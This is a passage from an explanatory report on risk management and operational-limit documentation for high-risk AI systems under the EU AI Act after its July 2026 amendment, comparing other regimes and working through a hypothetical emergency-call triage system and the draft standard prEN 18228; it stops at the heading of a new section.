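# Risk management for deployed high-risk AI systems and the documentation of their operational limits

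## Which rules require risk management for deployed AI, whom do they bind, and from when?

Risk management for a deployed AI system means finding out how the system can harm people, reducing that harm, and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. It begins before release and continues for as long as anyone uses the system, because users, data and surroundings change. The organisation responsible for the system also records what it has tested and under which conditions the results hold, so that a hospital or an employer knows when to stop relying on the output. Aviation, medicine and banking had similar practices long before machine learning.

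The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most detailed general law on risk management for deployed AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026, before its central requirements had begun to apply. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through an AI system's whole life, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

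### Systems, providers and deployers

A model is the trained mathematical component that turns an input into an output, such as a score between 0 and 1. An AI system combines the model with the parts around it, such as the software that feeds in the data, the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm, and the screen that someone reads. The AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. High-risk duties apply to the system. That makes practical sense because the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on the threshold, and a bad microphone can ruin the results even when the model hasn't changed.

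Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank or a school. A public agency that builds a tool for its own staff is both provider and deployer. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU.

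Under Article 25, a deployer or distributor becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects compliance or the assessed purpose), or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must then give the new one: technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider has none of these duties if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The change is useful for documenting operational limits because the organisation that ran the original tests is usually the only one that knows what they did not cover.

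### How a system becomes high-risk

The product route covers products regulated by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

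The use route is based on Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates creditworthiness, as well as systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances, police and firefighters.

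A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a person then makes. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

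The line between preparing a decision and influencing it is hard to draw, and the Commission was supposed to explain it by 2 February 2026. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The Commission's page still presents the text as a draft. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Until then, a provider near the boundary has to rely on the statute, the draft and its own documented judgement. Adoption will not make the guidelines law. Their section on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

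### Showing compliance, and the price of failing

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Risk management is one of them, alongside data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For Annex I products, the assessment is part of the procedure that product law already requires, so the body that examines a medical device also examines the AI in it. For Annex III uses, providers mostly assess their own systems, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The provider of a system that sorts job applicants or emergency calls therefore assesses its own risk file, and an authority might not review that file until something has gone wrong.

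Harmonised standards are meant to give these assessments some substance. They are European technical standards, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, but the rest, including the one on risk management, were still in development.

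Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extends that relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million. A mid-cap with €100 million in sales can now be fined up to €3 million for breaching its high-risk obligations, down from €15 million under the old rule. Member States set the detailed penalties and appoint the authorities. The think tank FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that several countries had yet to name a competent authority a year after the deadline.

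### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. Its recitals blame missing standards and slow national authorities for a compliance burden heavier than legislators had expected. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. These are the dates that matter for risk management:

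| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start of the AI Act, without the main high-risk rules |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines due on fitting AI risk management into existing product-safety procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts due that may limit some duties for Annex I products |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance due on post-market monitoring plans, with a template |
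| **2 December 2027** | **High-risk rules start for Annex III uses** |
| **2 August 2028** | **High-risk rules start for Annex I products** |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The two dates in bold are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so if CEN and CENELEC are delayed again, providers would have to meet the requirements without a standard to follow.

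Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold a single unit before the date may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change triggers all the obligations, including conformity assessment. The exemption has no general end date, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

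This gap is large enough that a recruitment tool that first reaches the market in November 2027 could run for years without an Article 9 risk management system, provided that nobody redesigns it. The rule also gives the provider a reason not to redesign it, even though the law's risk management process is meant to lead to corrections.

Almost none of the AI Act now applies directly to machinery, because legislators moved the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's own, including those on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled industrial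 press should therefore have similar duties under a different law. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the maker may rely on those written for the AI Act.

A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some duties for products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices. The limits can apply to Articles 9 to 15 (which include risk management, documentation and transparency) and Articles 17 to 25 (most obligations of providers and others in the supply chain). The Commission may set them only where the product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The acts setting these limits are due by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or Council can block them. A medical-device manufacturer therefore cannot yet know how much of Article 9 will apply to it in 2028, but Article 9(10) already allows it to combine its existing risk procedures with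 those the Article requires.

### Do the monitoring and incident duties already apply?

The amendment leaves it unclear whether providers of high-risk systems must already monitor them after release, as Article 72 requires, and report serious incidents, as Article 73 requires. Both articles are in Chapter IX of the Act, and the amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, so on a plain reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and does not apply yet.

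At least one specialist source takes the plain reading. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for providers of Annex I, Section A products, and says the amendment brought them forward. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The old Article 113 delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027, which was broad enough to cover monitoring and incident reporting for regulated products. The new version drops that phrase and names only three sections. Read literally, the amendment gives manufacturers a year less to prepare for these two duties, although legislators intended to give them more time.

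The European Commission's earlier statements do not settle the matter. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* (2025) announced that the incident rules would apply from August 2026, but the Annex III regime was then due to apply on the same day. The accompanying *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) addresses the duty to providers of high-risk AI systems, which leaves open who those providers are. By late July 2026 the Commission had not published a final version of the guidance.

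One argument against the plain reading is that a duty on "providers of high-risk AI systems" binds nobody while the rule that identifies those systems is suspended. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because Article 113 sets the starting date for systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2)", which suggests that the category could be used before Article 6 applies.

The grace period is a better argument. Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before Chapter III's date of application. The exemption is from "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, so it covers Articles 72 and 73 and everything else in the Act except the prohibitions. Every high-risk system now in service reached the market before December 2027 and is therefore exempt, at least until its design changes significantly on or after the relevant date. The phrase "date of application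 of Chapter III" weakens the argument, because some sections of that chapter, such as the one on notified bodies, already apply. But the recital on the grace period refers to systems marketed before the "relevant provisions" apply, which fits the new dates much better.

Other parts of the European Union's amending regulation support the same reading. The recital on machinery places Articles 72 and 73 with the high-risk requirements and is meant to align the whole package with August 2028. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027, and the plan is part of technical documentation that no provider has to draw up yet. Law firms seem to have read the text the same way. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists prohibited practices, general-purpose models, transparency and AI literacy as the matters enforceable from that day,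 and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client alert from another firm, identifies transparency as the main new compliance task.

Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably bind no provider in practice before 2 December 2027, or before 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, though only the Court of Justice could settle the question. A cautious provider might still start monitoring now, since waiting wrongly would have worse consequences than starting too early, and it will need the monitoring data for Article 9 anyway. Medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices and report serious incidents, whether or not the devices contain AI.

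### Rules and frameworks outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Operators must set up and run a risk management plan, arrange human oversight, protect users, and keep documents that show what they did. They must also be able to explain results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible. The Act does not expressly require anyone to state the conditions under which a system's performance holds. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly €20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing them.

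Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required deployers to run a risk management programme and developers to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decision-making due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law appears to drop the compulsory risk management programme but keep the developer's duty to tell deployers about intended uses and known limitations. Because the text has changed often, the current statute is a safer guide for providers than any summary.

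US banks have had supervisory guidance of this kind the longest. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which covers "model risk", the danger of loss from wrong or misused models. The agencies expected banks to have people independent of the developers validate models, to monitor models in use, to compare predictions with outcomes, and to document assumptions and limitations so that users understand them. In April 2026 the agencies appear to have replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that keeps these basic ideas, applies them more flexibly, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks can confirm the details with their supervisors. Neither document is a statute, but bank examiners can act on weaknesses they find.

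The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits and how far its results can be expected to generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. It sets no thresholds or test sizes, so two organisations can both follow it and produce evidence of very different strength.

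ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is also voluntary, though an outside auditor can certify that an organisation complies with it. It describes an AI management system that covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and treatment, impact assessment, monitoring, and information for users. Certification shows that an organisation has working procedures, but not that a particular product performs safely within a particular range. It also brings no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the standard is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

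## What must the risk management system contain?

Article 9 of the AI Act deals with each high-risk system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the organisation behind it. The amendment of July 2026 postponed Article 9 but left its text alone: the European Commission's *Article 9*, a page in its online edition of the Act, incorporates the amendment and marks no change. The provider must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, which the article describes as a "continuous iterative process". "System" here means an organised way of working, with people, procedures and records. It has four steps, and their letters matter later:

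- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the AI system for its intended purpose.
- (b) It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- (c) It evaluates other risks that may arise, using data from post-market monitoring, which is the provider's collection and review of experience after release.
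- (d) It adopts measures to address the risks.

The rest of the article sets an order for the measures, requires the provider to judge the remaining risk, and specifies how to test.

### An example: sorting emergency calls

A hypothetical system sorts emergency calls into life-threatening and other. A control centre receives 1,000 calls a day, of which 50 are life-threatening. While the caller talks to a call-taker, the system scores the call. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system marks the call as life-threatening and moves it to the front of the dispatch queue. All other calls wait their turn. The company that built the system is the provider and the control centre is the deployer. The system is high-risk under Annex III.

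Before release, the provider tested the system on recordings of 1,000 life-threatening calls. It caught 960, a sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) of 96%. The provider had required at least 94%. At 50 life-threatening calls a day, the system would miss about 2 a day. The provider assumes that call-takers working without the system catch 92% and so miss 4 a day. A real provider would have to measure that baseline, because much of the case for the system depends on it.

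### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

European standards bodies have supplied the vocabulary for step (a), mostly by adapting older product-safety standards. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page with the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard EN 18286, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Harm can be physical, psychological or economic, and covers injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard leads to harm through a hazardous situation, meaning circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. This last definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general safety vocabulary from which the draft also takes its definition of a hazard.

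In the example, one hazard is that the model scores a life-threatening call too low. This may have no consequences when ambulances are idle. The hazardous situation arises when a person in cardiac arrest waits in the ordinary queue because the system marked the call as "other". The harm is death or brain damage from the delay. Distinguishing them is useful because a provider can intervene at each point. A better model makes these errors rarer, a rule about waiting times shortens the exposure, and a call-taker who explains chest compressions over the phone limits the harm.

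A full list for this system would be much longer. False alarms send ambulances to people who could have waited, and the software can fail during a storm, when calls are most frequent. Recordings contain health data, and the model may work less well for some callers than for others. Article 9(9) also requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For example, a seven-year-old might report an emergency by saying "mummy won't wake up", and such wording may be rare in the training data.

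### Estimating and evaluating the risk

The provider estimates a risk by working out how probable and how severe the harm is, then evaluates it by deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Under the definitions in CEN's draft, severity doesn't have to be a number, and probability includes both exposure to the hazardous situation and the chance of avoiding the harm.

The 2 missed calls a day are therefore only part of the estimate, because some of those callers will still get help in time. If *q* is the share of missed calls in which the delay causes death or lasting injury, the expected harm is 2*q* cases a day with the system and 4*q* without it. The system halves the expected harm only if *q* is the same in both cases, and it may not be. People might mostly miss vague complaints that turn out to be serious, while the system might miss callers who can barely speak, for whom minutes count.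 If delay were more than twice as likely to cause serious harm in the calls the system misses as in those the call-takers miss, the system would do more harm than the call-takers despite missing fewer calls. A provider that knows only the sensitivity can't rule this out, so it needs to look at which calls the system missed.

Step (b) adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of the planned European standard prEN 18228, notes that misuse can be unintentional and that the behaviour of all types of users counts. For example, an understaffed control centre might send every call marked "other" to a recorded message at night. The provider designed the system to order the queue, with a call-taker answering every call, and the test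 results don't cover calls that nobody listens to. Callers whose emergencies the system had missed would lose their last chance of having a call-taker correct the error. The system could also interact badly with other software, such as a noise filter in a new telephone system that removes the sound of laboured breathing.

Step (c) covers unforeseen risks. Suppose the control centre begins to receive automatic calls from crash sensors in cars, and monitoring shows that the system gives them low scores because no one is speaking. The provider must evaluate that risk too. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting monitoring data.

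### Measures in a fixed order

Article 9(5) first requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must then add mitigation and control measures for risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training. In choosing measures, it must consider the technical knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the setting in which people will probably use the system.

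The order reflects long experience with machines. A guard over a blade protects even people who haven't read the warning label or don't remember it. A call-taker working at four in the morning is unlikely to remember a warning from deep in a manual.

A provider can reduce the hazard of a low score by lowering the threshold, so that the system marks more calls as life-threatening, but this also produces more false alarms. With 50 life-threatening calls a day, each extra percentage point of sensitivity catches half a call more per day. Each extra percentage point of the other 950 calls that the system wrongly marks adds 9.5 calls a day to the priority queue. Past some point, the false alarms delay help for the people the lower threshold was meant to protect. Better training data or a better model might reduce both kinds of error, so a provider should try those before adjusting the threshold.

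The provider in the example then adds two controls. Call-takers can move any call up the queue, and the software raises an alert when a call marked "other" has waited longer than a set time. Finally, the provider tells the control centre how many life-threatening calls the system missed in testing, warns that "other" does not mean "safe to wait", and trains call-takers to keep using their own judgement.

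Risk management measures can interfere with each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, a screen that explains every score might improve human oversight in theory but slow the call-taker down. The provider must balance the measures so that they reduce risk in practice.

### Tests against thresholds fixed beforehand

Article 9(6) requires testing to find the best risk management measures and to make sure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements. The provider can test at any stage of development but must do so before release. Testing may include real-world conditions, under the rules in Article 60. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

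"Prior" is the important word. The provider in the example set the threshold at 94% before it saw any results, because at that level the system would miss 3 calls a day, one fewer than the call-takers were assumed to miss. The system needed to catch 940 of the 1,000 test calls and caught 960. If it had caught only 930, the provider should have improved it or dropped it. Without a threshold on record, the provider could have accepted 93% on the grounds that the system still beat the call-takers, and nobody outside the company would have known that it had lowered the threshold.

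Sensitivity alone is not an adequate metric, because a system that marks every call as life-threatening has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless. The provider also needs a limit on false alarms, and probably another on the time the system takes to reach a result. Article 9 doesn't specify which metrics to use or how large a test must be. The provider needs statistical methods to judge whether 960 out of 1,000 is enough evidence for a promise of "at least 94%".

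### What remains: residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures are applied. Article 9(5) requires both the relevant residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable.

For the low-score hazard, the provider records a residual risk of about 2 missed calls a day, within its own maximum of 3. This estimate assumes that call-takers correct none of the system's errors, because the provider has no data on how often they would. People tend to defer to automated advice, so assuming that they catch half the errors could be badly wrong. The provider can lower the estimate if monitoring shows that call-takers catch many errors. It should also record the yearly figure, about 730 missed emergencies against 1,460 under the assumed baseline, because the yearly total shows more clearly how much risk it is accepting.

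Judging the overall risk is harder because missed calls, false alarms, outages and leaked health data have no common unit and can't be added up. Several risks that are each tolerable could still be too much in combination. For example, an outage that coincides with a queue full of false alarms is worse than either problem alone. The provider has to consider all the risks together and give reasons for its conclusion.

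### Two difficulties in the wording

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reduce from the risk management system, including the judgement on acceptability. The risks that are hardest to reduce would then get the least attention. The provider would also have to know whether it could reduce a risk before analysing it.

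The rule is easier to apply to specific cases. If a region has too few ambulances, people will die even when the system marks their calls correctly. The provider cannot change that through design or documentation, so Article 9 reasonably excludes this risk. If call-takers trust the system too much, the provider can redesign the screen and improve the training, so Article 9 covers that risk. It also covers the risk from silent calls. These give the model no usable input, and redesigning it will not help, but the provider can supply technical information telling the control centre not to rely on the system for such calls.

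Almost every risk from the system's own errors is covered, because providing information counts as mitigation and the provider can at least state when the system should not be used. The exclusion in Article 9(3) mainly concerns harm with other causes. Once a risk is in scope, all of the residual risk must be acceptable, including the part that no measure can remove. A sensible provider analyses risks before excluding any and records the reason for each exclusion. The scope clause of prEN 18228 supports this approach, since it covers risks "associated with an AI system" and contains no such exclusion. However, the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) remains open to interpretation, and a provider could use it to exclude a risk only because it is expensive to reduce.

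The other difficulty is that Article 9(2)(d) ties the measures to "the risks identified pursuant to point (a)". Point (a) covers only intended use, while point (b) covers misuse and point (c) covers risks found through monitoring. On a strict reading, the provider must evaluate the danger of the night-time recorded message and the low scores for crash sensors but does not have to address either.

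For the crash sensors, one answer is that the process is iterative. A risk revealed by monitoring is a known risk in the next round, so point (a) covers it as long as it arises in intended use. That argument doesn't work for risks from misuse, which stay outside point (a) in every round. Article 9(5) provides a stronger answer. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which refers to the whole paragraph. It also requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, however the provider discovered the hazard. It would also be odd for a law to require an evaluation that could never lead to action.

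The strict reading is therefore probably wrong, and a provider that relied on it would take a considerable legal risk for little gain. The draft standard is harder to read that way, because it includes misuse in risk identification and ends its chapter on post-market activities with a clause on actions to take.

### How draft standard prEN 18228 organises the work

The draft that CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026 turns Article 9 into a sequence of tasks and documents. The main clauses correspond to the article roughly as follows:

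| Article 9 | Draft prEN 18228 | Emergency-call system |
|---|---|---|
| Documented process, regular review: 9(1), 9(2) | Plan, risk management file, review | A schedule of reviews and one file for all records |
| Identification: 9(2)(a) | Intended purpose, hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations | Life-threatening call scored too low |
| Estimation, evaluation, misuse: 9(2)(b) | Foreseeable misuse, risk estimation, risk evaluation | 2 missed calls a day; calls sent to a recorded message |
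| Risks from monitoring: 9(2)(c) | Post-market collection and review of information, actions | Low scores for crash sensors |
| Measures in order: 9(5) | Hierarchy of risk control, verification of measures | Better model, waiting-time alert, training |
| Testing: 9(6) to 9(8) | Test plan, real-world testing, test reports | 94% required, 96% achieved |
| Residual risk: 9(5) | Residual risk for each hazard, then overall | 2 missed calls against a maximum of 3; false alarms weighed with them |

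The risk management plan, written early, sets out how the provider will manage risk. The risk management file contains the records and other documents this work produces, including, under the draft, the written test plan. An authority that opens the file should be able to trace the low-score hazard from its discovery to the decision to accept 2 missed calls a day, and to see that the 94% was recorded before the results.

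The draft's main addition is a requirement that the provider establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable but gives no criteria for deciding what is acceptable. The draft has separate procedures for the residual risk of individual hazards and for the overall residual risk, and the provider's management must have a policy for setting the criteria. In the example, a criterion specific enough for someone else to check might read: "The system misses no more than 3 life-threatening calls a day on average, and no more than call-takers would miss without it."

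Makers of medical devices will recognize the structure. The draft's definition of the risk management file comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for those devices, and most of the draft's chapters have counterparts there in nearly the same order. However, ISO 14971 has a separate clause on weighing a device's benefits against a residual risk that the manufacturer can't practicably reduce further. The draft's list of clauses contains no such step, and Article 9 doesn't mention benefits. The provider of the emergency-call system will want to argue that the system halves the number of missed calls. It can build that comparison into its criteria, but neither the draft nor Article 9 specifies how much risk a benefit may justify.

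The draft links acceptability to the state of the art, meaning good practice that experts generally accept, not necessarily the latest research. This standard changes as practice improves. If competing systems come to catch 99% of life-threatening calls, a provider can no longer justify catching 96% just by pointing out that call-takers catch 92%.

According to its cover page, the draft prEN 18228 is not a European Standard and may change without notice. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards institute's page for the draft, lists 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for public comments in Germany. The committee still has to address the comments, the members have to approve a final text, and the Commission has to cite it in the Official Journal.

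### The quality management standard EN 18286

EN 18286 has already gone through these stages. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, its use as a harmonised standard began on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Going from a draft for comment to a citation took about a year. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be ready around May 2027, though the German comment period makes a later date more likely. The rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, so providers may have only a few months with the final text.

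The two standards divide the work between the organisation and the product. EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities that keep its products in line with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of related standards. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 had clauses on competence, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring and incident reports, and it took its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228. For the emergency-call system, quality management determines who may change the threshold, who must approve the change and where the change is recorded. Risk management determines what the change would do to callers, and without it a provider could follow its procedures correctly and still approve a dangerous threshold.

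Following EN 18286 doesn't show that a system meets Article 9. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes compliance with Articles 9 to 15 as presumed only as far as a cited standard covers their requirements, and no cited standard yet covers risk management as prEN 18228 is meant to. In the meantime, providers can use other methods. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 allowed other standards or the provider's own technical solutions, as long as these meet the legal requirement. A medical-device maker would naturally extend its ISO 14971 process, and other providers could borrow from that standard.

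Writing the two standards at different speeds has led to a mismatch in their cross-references. The same draft of EN 18286 referred readers to Annexes D and F of prEN 18228 for guidance on fundamental rights, but the May 2026 version of prEN 18228 has that guidance in Annex C and has no Annex F. The mismatch is trivial to fix, but it shows that a finished standard can depend on one that is still changing.

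### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider judges first, since it runs the process and, for most Annex III uses, assesses its own compliance. The draft standard requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels itself.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Teichmann connects Article 9(5) with the industrial safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This reading would give the provider's judgement some structure. Providers would have to keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk was still unacceptable after the best available measures, they should not release the system.

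The principle has the advantage of long use, but it doesn't quite match the article's wording. Suppose another year of development would raise the emergency-call system's sensitivity from 96% to 97%, catching about 180 more life-threatening calls a year. Under Teichmann's reading, the provider would compare this gain with the cost. But Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost, and the year's work is clearly feasible. Other parts of the article support Teichmann's reading, since measures must be "appropriate and targeted" and Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. Cost probably has to play some role, because unlimited money could make almost any system slightly better. A provider that gives cost as its reason for stopping should still expect an authority to question that reason.

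Risks to fundamental rights are harder to handle. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act follows EU product-safety law, unlike the EU's earlier digital laws. Product-safety law works well for injuries, which people can count, but it has rarely dealt with discrimination or loss of privacy. Teichmann points out that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for such harms, and argues that weighing these harms against AI's benefits takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

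The emergency-call system shows why. Suppose that 5 of the 50 life-threatening calls a day come from people who speak the local language with difficulty, and that the system catches 4 of these and 44 of the other 45. It passes its test because it catches 48 of 50 overall, or 96%. If call-takers catch 92% in both groups, they miss 0.4 calls a day from the smaller group, where the system misses 1, and 3.6 from everyone else, where the system also misses 1. The system saves lives overall but makes emergency care worse for a minority. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a gain for most callers can justify a loss for a few, which no further measurement can settle. The provider also has a commercial interest in the answer.

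Defenders of this arrangement point out that high-risk uses range from exam scoring to ambulance dispatch, so no legislator could write one acceptable error rate for all of them. The provider knows its system best, and it must put its criteria in writing, where an authority can examine them and impose a fine. This argument is persuasive for the total number of missed calls, because an outsider can check the arithmetic and dispute the baseline. It is less persuasive for the loss to the smaller group, because an authority would have to object to a value judgement without a standard that sets the limit, and probably after the system had been in use for some time.

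Another reply is that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and its case law already provide a legal yardstick for rights. Teichmann mentions both as reference points, and Annex C of the draft standard discusses criteria for interference with rights. But courts usually decide whether a particular interference was justified, and seldom say how often a machine may interfere. The annex is also informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements, and one of its sections deals with differences in the protection of rights.

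Consultation could bring in the people who bear the risk. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, though that annex is also only informative. The draft also lists consulting people who may be affected as one way to verify that measures against risks to those rights work. In the example, a group that represents migrants might well have asked for results by language before release. The provider could then have added a criterion that no group of callers may fare worse than it would with call-takers alone, which the system would fail on the illustrative figures.

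Even if providers set the levels, the standards bodies still define the proper procedure for setting them, and critics object to that as well. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group complained that the bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. It also accused the Commission of failing to ensure balanced representation of interests.

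Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, the Commission must assess each finished standard against its original request before citing it in the Official Journal, so a private committee can't create a presumption of compliance on its own. CEN-CENELEC also notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. Both points have some merit, but the Commission's review comes after the committee has made most of its choices, and one consumer organisation's involvement doesn't show that the committee was balanced. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell which objections the experts heard and why they rejected them.

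The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The inquiry found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case page (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness in this work. The request isn't binding, and it doesn't invalidate EN 18286 or stop work on prEN 18228.

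The Commission's proposals of October 2026 would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). More small companies on the committees would help the firms that have to apply the standards, but people affected by the AI systems, such as those who call an ambulance, have different interests. Faster standard-setting could also make the process less open, since consultation takes time and the standard on risk management is already late.

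## What is an operational limit, and which documents must state it?

An operational limit is a stated condition beyond which the provider does not vouch for the system's performance. The provider of the emergency-call system accepted 2 missed calls a day based on 1,000 recordings, so its judgement holds only for calls like those. Nobody has shown, for instance, how the system handles a call in another language. The AI Act does not define the term "operational limit", but a duty to state such limits follows from several of its articles.

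### Where the duty comes from

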